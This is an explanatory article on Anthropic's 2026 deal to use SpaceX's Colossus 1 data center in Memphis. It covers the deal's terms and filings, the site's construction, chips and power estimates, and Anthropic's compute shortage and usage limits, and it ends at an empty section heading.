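# Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center

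## What did Anthropic and SpaceX agree in May 2026?

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a large data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. Musk's AI company, xAI, built it in 2024 to train Grok, a chatbot that competes with Claude, and SpaceX acquired it by taking over xAI in February 2026. Two weeks after the announcement, SpaceX disclosed that the rent was $1.25 billion a month. By October, further agreements had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion.

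Ami Vora, Anthropic's head of product, announced the agreement at the company's developer conference in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*. SpaceX issued its own statement the same day.

The choice of partner surprised people. Three months earlier, Musk had written on X that Anthropic was "evil" and "misanthropic" and that it hated Western civilization (Roytburg, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, 2026). Now he wrote that he had spent time with the Anthropic team and that "no one set off my evil detector" (quoted in Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) points to a motive that doesn't depend on Musk having changed his mind. He was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, and the deal let him get paid for helping OpenAI's main rival.

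It was also odd for an AI developer to rent out computing capacity when its competitors could not get enough. Ji reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw the deal as evidence against Grok staying among the leading models, because a company still in that race would keep its capacity. Musk replied that his engineers had already moved their training work to Colossus 2, a larger and newer site nearby. That only partly answers Mollick, because a SpaceX filing showed two weeks later that the agreements also included capacity at Colossus 2.

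### The companies and the merger

Anthropic sells Claude subscriptions to individuals (Pro and Max) and organizations (Team and Enterprise). Programmers use Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, and other companies build products that send requests to Claude through its API. Sales were growing very fast at the time of the deal. Ji puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at more than $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

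Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers, and the company released the first version of Grok that November. In March 2025 he combined xAI with X. By then xAI also built data centers, and it had chosen Memphis for the first Colossus in 2024.

SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI. Musk controlled both companies, so the purchase was more a reorganization of his holdings than a takeover. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that it brought Grok, X and the Starlink satellite internet service into one company ahead of a sale of SpaceX shares to the public. Musk also gave a longer-term reason, which is that he wants to run data centers in space, where he thinks they will avoid the cost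 of electricity on Earth. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) also presents this as the aim of the merger.

SpaceX acquired Colossus 1, in Memphis, when it bought the company that had built the data center. By May 2026, when it made the agreement with Anthropic, the rocket company had owned an AI business for three months.

The AI business has changed its name twice since the deal, so press coverage refers to the same business by several names. On the day of the Anthropic deal, Musk posted that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, the AI products of SpaceX, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The statement about Colossus 1 already used the new name, although the full rebranding came in July. On 4 October, Musk said he would rename the unit SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI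 to SpaceXSI* (2026) and Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) trace this change to President Donald Trump, who wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By the end of October, the unit's terms of service used the name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

### Chips, megawatts, training and filings

Companies describe a data center like Colossus 1 by its chips and its electricity. The chips here are Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units). An ordinary processor works through hard problems more or less one at a time, while a GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once. NDTV compares the ordinary processor to a brilliant professor and the GPU to a stadium full of math students. GPUs suit AI because a language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers many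 times. Most of that arithmetic can be done in parallel.

A watt measures how fast a machine uses electricity, and a megawatt is a million watts. The 300 megawatts Anthropic mentioned is about what 250,000 American homes draw on average. Divided among 220,000 GPUs, it is roughly 1,400 watts each. That is about twice what an Nvidia H100, one of the chip types at the site, uses at full load. The difference goes to other equipment, such as ordinary processors and networking. Anthropic did not say whether its figure includes cooling. The industry measures data centers in megawatts because power is often the hardest thing to obtain, and because the unit means the same thing for each new generation of chips. Bigger projects are measured in gigawatts, each a thousand megawatts.

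The chips can be used for training or inference. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its numbers a little at a time, often for weeks or months. During a large training run, thousands of GPUs constantly share results, so slow connections or mismatched chips can delay all the others. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks Claude a question. Each request needs only a small group of chips for a short time, and a company can spread requests over different sites and hardware. xAI built Colossus 1 for training. Anthropic said it wanted the site for its subscribers, which in practice means inference, though neither company ruled out training there in its statement.

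Most of what the public knows about the money comes from SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), dated 20 May. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The SEC has not vouched for the filing's accuracy, but investors can sue over false statements in it, so a figure found there deserves more trust than the same figure in a blog post or on X.

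The passage on Anthropic, which the programmer Willison (2026) copied out the day it appeared, describes "Cloud Services Agreements" for compute at both Colossus sites. SpaceX keeps the building and the chips, and Anthropic buys the use of them, so "rental" is a slightly loose word for the deal, though Musk spoke of leasing.

### The two announcements of 6 May

None of that was public on the day itself, when the only sources were two short statements and some posts by Musk.

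Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* is written mainly for customers. It opens by announcing higher limits on how much customers can use Claude in a given period, and presents the SpaceX deal as part of the explanation. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) reads more like an advertisement for the hardware, which it calls "one of the world's largest and fastest-deployed AI supercomputers".

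In their statements, both companies give the number of chips as over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and say the capacity will help Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. Only Anthropic gives the power (more than 300 megawatts) and a date for its access ("within the month"), and only SpaceX lists the types of chip (H100, H200 and GB200). The H100 and H200 belong to the same Nvidia generation, though the H200 has more memory, and the GB200 is newer and much more powerful. SpaceX did not say how many it had of each, so the count of 220,000 is only a rough guide to how much computing Anthropic was getting.

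Anthropic wrote that it would use "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, while SpaceX wrote only that it would provide "access". This is probably just a difference in wording, since Musk posted that he was fine with leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic and didn't mention keeping part of it back.

Colossus 1 provides much less capacity than the other recent compute deals listed in Anthropic's statement, but it was available sooner. The agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, and the one with Google and the chip designer Broadcom covers another 5, each more than fifteen times the size of the Memphis site. Amazon was to deliver nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and the Google and Broadcom capacity starts to arrive only in 2027. SpaceX already had a finished building full of working chips. Anthropic was turning customers away at busy hours, so 300 megawatts in May could be worth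 more to it than several gigawatts a year or two later.

Almost half of SpaceX's statement is about outer space. Both companies said that Anthropic had "expressed interest" in helping to develop several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit. This expression of interest is not binding, and SpaceX added the condition that engineers first overcome the technical challenges.

Neither statement gave the price, the length of the agreement, or the terms on which either side could leave it. Musk said in a reply on X that SpaceX could take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but Roytburg found no such clause in the press release and could not establish whether the contract had one. Neither company mentioned Colossus 2.

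Outsiders had to guess the deal's value, and at least one estimate was far too low. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, told Roytburg that the deal would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, while the S-1 implied $15 billion. The figures are not directly comparable, because Chkaiban was considering only Colossus 1 and the filing covered capacity at both sites. But readers of the two announcements could not have known that the deal included a second site.

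### Main events, May to December 2026

- 6 May: Anthropic and SpaceX announce the agreement on Colossus 1.
- 20 May: SpaceX files its S-1, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) works out the three-year total.
- 28 May: Musk describes the arrangement on X as a 180-day lease, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.
- 12 June: SpaceX goes public; Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report of technical trouble at the site.
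- 23 June: The startup Reflection AI becomes another tenant, at $150 million a month, reports Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*.
- Late September: Anthropic's confidential prospectus puts its SpaceX agreements at up to $84.5 billion, according to 龙, in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, citing Reuters.
- October: Anthropic's own S-1 shows that neither side can give notice before January 2027, Cape Fear Advisors find.
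- 29 October: Anthropic turns out to have supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, citing Bloomberg.
- 10 November: An Anthropic filing gives the new maximum of $120.5 billion, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议*.
- 23 November: Musk says Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).
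- 26 November: SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, reports Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.
- December: Anthropic expects to have all the contracted capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month, TMTPost reports.

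## What is Colossus 1, and how was it built?

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul Lowry Road, in an industrial park in Memphis. xAI began converting the building in the spring of 2024 and had 100,000 Nvidia chips there by September and about 230,000 in July 2025. The existing building appealed to xAI partly because work inside could start at once.

The dates and sizes below come from *Colossus 1*, a running record of the site by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI measures a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. It also estimates IT power, the electricity the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and losses.

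| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Construction starts with a new road |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | $1.3 billion | First chips |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion | First full cluster of H100s |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion | 50,000 more H100s and 50,000 H200s |
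| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion | 30,000 Blackwell chips |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | $10.2 billion | Changes to cooling and power supply |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion | New substation due to be in use |

### From 100,000 chips to 230,000

The first cluster used fairly standard parts in very large quantities. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on the machine, describes servers with eight H100s each and racks of eight servers, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,560 racks. Supermicro and Dell each supplied half the racks. xAI made a less obvious choice for the network, connecting the chips with a version of Ethernet, the technology that links computers in ordinary offices. Builders of AI clusters had often preferred a specialized alternative called InfiniBand. According to NVIDIA (2024), its Ethernet equipment sustained 95%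 of the possible data throughput at Colossus, against 60% for standard Ethernet. Nvidia was advertising its own product, but a cluster of this size does depend on the network almost as much as on the chips.

*Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Musk wanted to double the cluster within a few months. The doubling took until about February 2025, when xAI was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. BigDATAwire's *Colossus AI Hits 200,000 GPUs as Musk Ramps Up AI Ambitions* (2025) dates full operation to May, when a new substation was connecting the site to the main grid. At that time the grid supplied 150 megawatts, little more than half of what Epoch AI estimates 200,000 chips need, and xAI also ran gas turbines on the site.

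The last big addition came in July 2025. In a post on X reproduced by LatestLY, Musk wrote that 230,000 GPUs were training Grok at Colossus 1, including 30,000 GB200s. The GB200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Musk added that "inference is done by our cloud providers", so Colossus 1 was then used only for training, while other companies' machines generated Grok's answers to users.

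### The 19-day and 122-day records

According to NVIDIA, xAI took 122 days to complete the first cluster, including the building work, and training began 19 days after the first rack of servers rolled onto the floor. Both figures are cited as the build time.

Some later accounts applied the 19-day figure to the whole project. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised the speed on a podcast in October 2024 and called it "superhuman". Business Insider then reported that xAI had built a supercomputer in 19 days, though it also quoted Musk's figure of 122 days. In TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang talks about Elon Musk building world's largest supercomputer*, the 19 days run from approving the concept, through building the factory, to the first training. That cannot be right, because construction had started by late April and the first 100,000 chips came online around the beginning of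 September.

The 122-day figure is much better supported. Counting back from 2 September gives 3 May, nine days after the new road that Epoch AI takes as the start of construction. The choice of starting point could explain so small a gap. But Semafor, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that xAI first got all 100,000 chips running at the same time only in late September, after the 122 days had ended. Until then, industry experts had doubted that the company had enough power or the technical ability to do it.

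SpaceX promoted the record to investors in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its filing for the stock market listing, which compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. That benchmark is for a "greenfield" site, where the builder starts with empty land, whereas xAI started with a factory. xAI also did not wait for the electricity company. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a firm that tracks power projects, reports that mobile gas generators arrived in June 2024, when utilities were quoting waits of years. Filling a building with 100,000 working chips in four months was still very fast, but part of the difference from the benchmark comes from the steps xAI skipped rather than the speed of its engineers.

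SpaceX gives an even shorter time, 91 days, for the first cluster at Colossus 2, but that count must leave out months of preparation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates land clearing at the site to February 2025, and in September the gas turbines that were to power it still lacked some connections.

### Why the estimate dropped in September 2025

In the table, Colossus 1's computing power drops by almost a quarter in September 2025 and returns to its earlier level in November. The difference came from changes to the equipment around the building, and xAI probably didn't remove any chips.

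Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a data center can run only as many chips as it can both power and cool. xAI had first cooled the site partly with air-cooled chillers, which use rows of small fans to blow air over refrigerant coils. It was now replacing them with cooling towers, which have a few very large fans and remove heat by evaporating water. A satellite image from 17 September shows that some chillers were gone and large towers had appeared. It also shows a new substation that looked finished but had no visible connection to the building. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 268 megawatts and kept it there in October because construction was continuing around the towers and the substation.

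The Colossus case study in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses statements by the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, to work out how much power each of the site's three substations could deliver. A small older substation provided 8 megawatts and a new one provided 142, for a total of 150 megawatts in May 2025. The utility expected the third to add another 150 megawatts that fall.

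That expectation is the reason for the November recovery. The first image in Epoch AI's record showing cables running from the substation to the building dates from 11 February 2026. By then, the chillers were out of use and the towers did all the cooling. The capacity could have come back at any point between late October and that date, so it was back well before Anthropic arrived.

The depth of the dip is also uncertain. On 16 September, one day before the image, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted roughly 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwell chips at the site and described the cluster as fully operational. They may have been using Musk's numbers from July, or the remaining chillers and the new towers may have been able to carry more of the load than the image suggested. The figure of 209,000 is best read as a guess at what the site could run that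 month, not as a sign that chips were removed.

### How Epoch AI gets its numbers

Nobody can see a GPU from space. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group works from things that are visible, above all the cooling equipment. Its researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. They compare these with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then they calculate:

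IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers with two fans each came to 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

The method works only if the researchers identify the equipment correctly. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Even when they identify the type correctly, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, based on the equipment's specifications. In practice, the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it, and the group thinks 80% of its power estimates are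 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the estimate of 340 megawatts, that gives a range of about 240 to 480. The Federation of American Scientists gives a similar range for Colossus 1, about 200 to 500 megawatts, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from Epoch AI's calculations.

When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it prefers a second formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

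Here the 1.14 covers networking and other equipment outside the AI servers. The estimates for Colossus 1 appear to come from this formula. They double when the chip count doubles, from 139 megawatts for 100,000 H100s to 278 for 200,000 Hopper chips, and the 30,000 Blackwell chips add another 62. This makes them more precise than any estimate from a satellite image, but also dependent on Musk, whose breakdown of the GPUs on X is one of the sources Epoch AI lists. The images, the utility's statement and the turbine permit show a building with roughly enough power and cooling for that many chips, which makes the count plausible but can't confirm it.

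The cost estimate is even rougher. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt at every site, regardless of which chips the owner bought or when. For 0.34 gigawatts, this gives the $12.9 billion in the table, of which about $8.8 billion would be for servers and networking and $4.1 billion for the building, land and utility works. xAI may have spent a quite different amount, because it reused a factory shell and negotiated its own chip prices. The capital cost seems to fall by $2.7 billion in September 2025 because the power estimate used to calculate it fell.

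### Reconciling the chip counts

Musk's breakdown, as Epoch AI uses it, is 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips. That is 230,000 chips, but 276,000 H100-equivalents. The difference comes entirely from the Blackwells:

- 150,000 H100s count as 150,000.
- 50,000 H200s count as 50,000, because the H200's extra memory does not raise its peak computing speed.
- 30,000 Blackwell chips count as about 76,000, because each can do about 2.5 times as many calculations per second.

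Strictly, "GB200" refers to a module that contains two Blackwell GPUs, so 30,000 GB200s could mean 60,000 GPUs. But Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs when they quote such numbers, and Musk's total of 230,000 adds up only if he was counting single GPUs.

In May 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX announced "over 220,000" GPUs, which is consistent with a count of 230,000 but would be an odd way to round it. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports a count by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities that includes only 20,000 GB200s, for a total of exactly 220,000. By that count, the site would have about 251,000 H100-equivalents and draw about 319 megawatts. It is unclear which count is right. The higher one comes from the owner, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave the same number two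 months later. Mirae Asset may have chosen its figure to fit the announcement. The site's computing power differs by less than a tenth between the two counts.

Epoch AI presumes that the announced "more than 300 megawatts" means IT power, which excludes cooling. The chips' power needs support this, since even 220,000 of the older Hopper chips, at about 1,390 watts each, would need 306 megawatts before cooling. If the 300 megawatts had to cover the whole site, Epoch AI's usual allowance for overhead at a company like xAI would leave only about 215 megawatts for the computers, too little to run the chips that both companies advertised. Anthropic may instead have counted only the AI servers, without the networking around them, which would lower the estimate from 340 megawatts to 298. Under either reading, the estimate and the announcement agree within the method's margin of error.

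### Mixed chips in training and inference

Colossus 1 had a mixture of chips mostly because xAI built it quickly and installed what it could get at the time. Whether the mixture matters depends on what the chips are used for.

In a large training run, all the GPUs must finish one step and combine their results before any can begin the next. A slow chip therefore holds up the rest, which engineers call the straggler effect. Suppose xAI had trained one model on all 230,000 chips and given each an equal share of the data. A Blackwell chip would finish in 40% of the time an H100 needed and sit idle for the other 60%. The cluster would perform like 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, wasting about a sixth of its computing power.

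That loss is real but not disastrous. Engineers can reduce it by giving the faster chips more work, or by training on the 200,000 Hopper chips and using the Blackwells for something else. xAI was training Grok there in 2024, when all the chips were H100s, and Musk said it was still doing so after the Blackwells arrived, so the Tom's Hardware headline that the design "couldn't be used to train Grok" goes too far. The site also has two generations of chip, not the three that Tom's Hardware counts. Later reports say SpaceX struggled to use Colossus 1 for its newest models. The mix of chips can't be the only reason, and Constantin also mentions the aging network.

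In inference, each small group of chips handles its own requests, so no group has to wait for another. A group of H100s takes longer to answer than a group of Blackwells, but it delays only its own users. The capacities therefore add up, and the 30,000 Blackwell chips contribute their full 76,000 H100-equivalents. The load is also steadier than in training, which The Information describes as "bursty" because researchers stop between runs to study the results and decide what to do next.

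Because the hardware is mixed, the tenant's engineers still have to tune their software for both generations. H100-equivalents are also only a rough guide to how many Claude users the site can serve. Epoch AI calculates them from peak speed in an 8-bit number format because developers mostly use that format for training, but inference often uses formats with fewer bits. The measure also excludes memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100, even though its extra memory helps it answer many people at once.

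### Colossus 1 beside the largest sites of 2026

Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data center by computing power for nine months, according to Epoch AI. It passed a Google site in Nebraska in September 2024 and was overtaken in June 2025 by New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana. Anthropic uses New Carlisle, so it already had access to a larger data center than Colossus 1 almost a year before its deal with SpaceX. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still called Colossus 1 the largest in September 2025, but they meant the largest single cluster in full operation and left Google out of the comparison.

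The record has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Epoch AI gives these figures for the leading sites in late 2026, with Colossus 1 added at the bottom:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
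| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | 340 MW | 276,000 |

Colossus 1 now has a third of New Carlisle's power and a quarter of Colossus 2's computing capacity. It accounts for a little over 2% of the 15.1 gigawatts at the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers. It is also less efficient because it is older. It gets about 810 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Colossus 2, which has only Blackwell chips, gets about 1,180. Epoch AI expects SpaceX to have a third building ready at Colossus 2 in February 2027, and projects that the site will have gained another 712,000 H100-equivalents by then, more than two and a half times what Anthropic rents at Colossus 1.

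## Why was Anthropic short of compute?

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand for Claude. At the developer conference where Anthropic announced the deal, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had "tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year", according to VentureBeat. Anthropic instead grew at a rate of 80x in the first quarter of 2026, which he gave as the reason for its "difficulties with compute".

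### What the 80-fold figure means

Amodei was quoting an annualized rate, as he indicated by saying "if you were to annualize it" in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. Annualizing a quarter's growth means assuming the same growth for three more quarters. A business that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so his remark means that Anthropic's revenue and usage roughly tripled between the start of January and the end of March.

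The company's run-rates fit this. VentureBeat lists $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. Anthropic must have passed $27 billion, triple the 2025 figure, around the end of March.

Some of the coverage dropped the condition. The headline of the Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is wrong, although the article gives the rate correctly. Growing 80-fold in one quarter would have taken the run-rate from $9 billion to $720 billion.

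VentureBeat also overstates the surprise when it puts growth at eight times Anthropic's forecast. Tenfold growth in a year means multiplying by about 1.78 each quarter, so the plan would have taken the run-rate from $9 billion to $16 billion by the end of March. Anthropic reached about $27 billion, which is 1.7 times the plan. A company growing tenfold a year needs almost six months to triple, and Anthropic tripled in three, so it reached that revenue about three months early. A miss of that size was still hard to fix, because even xAI, starting with an existing factory, had needed four months to fill a building with chips.

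### Revenue in Anthropic's own filing

An annualized rate also can't show whether the growth will last. The best evidence for that is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October ahead of its own stock market listing, and in the amended version of 2 November. Parekh (2026) gives the annual revenue from the filing in *AI* as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Auditors must check the annual accounts in an S-1, but they have not audited the 2026 quarters, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

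| Quarter | Revenue | Multiple of previous quarter | Same growth, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1 | 19-fold |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8 | 10-fold |
| Q4 2025 | $2.1 billion | 1.5 | 5-fold |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3 | 28-fold |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4 | 36-fold |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5 | 5-fold |

The figures for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting the other quarters from half-year and annual totals. Before the filing, press reports put the figure for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.8 billion.

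The last column jumps from 5 to 28 to 36 and back to 5 within a year, so little can be concluded from any one entry. Quarterly revenue actually grew about twelvefold over the year to September 2026, only a little more than the tenfold growth Anthropic had planned for. Most of the trouble therefore came from how uneven the growth was.

The table shows 28-fold growth for the first quarter, while Amodei said 80-fold, because the table compares the whole quarter's revenue with the previous quarter's. Run-rate growth compares the end of March with the end of December, so it captures a surge late in the quarter that appears in the quarterly totals only in the second quarter. Annualized second-quarter revenue is $46 billion.

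According to VentureBeat, OpenAI has argued internally that the $30 billion run-rate was about $8 billion too high because Anthropic counts sales made through Amazon's and Google's clouds in full instead of deducting the partner's cut. The filing is consistent with the run-rates. If the rate climbed steadily from $9 billion to $30 billion, it averaged $19.5 billion, or about $4.9 billion a quarter, close to the $4.73 billion in the filing. This doesn't show which way of counting is better.

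The accounts also show that revenue grew much faster than spending on compute. By Parekh's figures, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while spending on compute was 4 times as high. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents by mid-2026. This drop is consistent with Anthropic having bought too few chips to serve its customers, though some of it must come from more efficient models and from customers paying for more valuable work.

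### Rationing before 6 May

Anthropic began by encouraging customers to use Claude at quieter times. From 13 to 28 March 2026, it doubled most users' usage limit for each five-hour session, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) presents this as a limited-time offer and doesn't mention a shortage, though the choice of hours suggests one.

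Before the offer ended, the company tightened session limits during those same weekday hours. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, explained on X that users on the free, Pro and Max plans would now reach their limits faster between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 27 March that his explanation followed days of unanswered complaints. Shihipar said that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. He said the change would affect Pro subscribers most, and that only about 2% of people on the largest Max plan would notice a real difference. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) described the company as under "extraordinary strain" at a critical moment.

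Anthropic left its existing weekly caps unchanged, so subscribers who could move work to the afternoon or evening lost no usage over the week. This makes sense for a company short of inference capacity, because it needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day and can't save unused capacity from the night for later.

In April, Anthropic acknowledged "inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and said this had affected Claude's reliability and performance, especially at peak times. According to Axios, the shortage had also led to a shift toward usage-based pricing by 6 May. Customers on this kind of pricing pay for the amount of text Claude processes instead of a flat subscription fee.

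Software bugs, rather than a lack of chips, caused some of the customer complaints that spring. Many customers said Claude Code had become worse, and some said on social media that they were canceling. Anthropic at first said it could not reproduce the problem. In late April it admitted that three bugs had been degrading Claude Code since 4 March, and that its internal tests had missed them. More compute did help with usage limits, which Anthropic raised on the day of the SpaceX deal.

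### Why coding agents need so much compute

Much of the new demand came from Claude Code, which Anthropic launched publicly in mid-2025. By February 2026 its weekly users had doubled since 1 January, and its run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion. That was less than a fifth of Anthropic's $14 billion total, so VentureBeat exaggerates when it describes the company's growth as largely "a single-product story". Because of how it works, Claude Code probably accounts for a larger share of the strain on compute than of revenue.

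A coding agent can make one request to the model after another without a person typing anything in between, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next. The agent reads the existing code, plans a series of steps, carries one out, checks the result and decides what to do next, and each of these actions is another request. Developers who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week working with it, and engineers at Anthropic often run several agents at once.

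Each request is also longer. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the work grows with the number of tokens. Take a simple example with invented numbers:

- In a chat, a person asks a question of 500 tokens and gets an answer of 500, so the model handles 1,000.
- An agent starts by reading 20,000 tokens of code and takes 50 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens of new text and test results.
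- If the model rereads everything at each step, it handles about 2.2 million tokens.
- If the developer stores the results of earlier reading, a technique called caching, the model handles about 70,000 new tokens.

Even with caching, one coding task uses 70 times as many tokens as the chat. Real tasks vary a great deal, and the token count is only a rough guide to chip time, because a model needs more of it to write a token than to read one.

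About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from enterprises that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic earns more when those customers run more agents. A Pro or Max subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long an agent runs, so Anthropic has to control that use with limits. This is probably why the March cuts fell on subscribers.

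### The capacity on order

Anthropic's much larger deals with Google and Broadcom and with Amazon were only weeks old when it turned to SpaceX. It had signed the first in early April 2026 and the second less than a month later. In November 2025 it had announced its own program of US data centers, starting in Texas and New York (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Its partner for building data centers is Fluidstack, a cloud company. The table compares these deals with the Memphis site.

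| Supplier | Size | When the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | 0.3 GW | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW, for over $100 billion in ten years | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, the rest later |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | From 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $31 billion of cloud capacity | Mostly late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of data centers | Probably late 2026 or 2027, if building takes one to two years |

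When Anthropic can't serve a request in June 2026, it loses a sale that it can't recover with spare chips the following January. This is true even though a 5-gigawatt project could supply as much compute in two weeks as Colossus 1 could from June to December.

It may also lose the customer. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A programmer who keeps hitting a limit can switch to OpenAI's or Google's coding tool right away. Waiting for the larger sites would have given rivals most of a year to win over these customers.

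Colossus 1 also suited Anthropic technically. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and that it spent years building software that decides which work goes to which chips. Colossus 1 was full of Nvidia GPUs, which Claude already ran on, so Anthropic could use it within weeks.

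Data centers that have been contracted but not yet built can also be delayed. Parekh wrote in October that some former bitcoin miners building data centers for Anthropic had renegotiated their leases and pushed back delivery dates. One builder had agreed to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns at a Texas site for Fluidstack.

### Was Anthropic too cautious?

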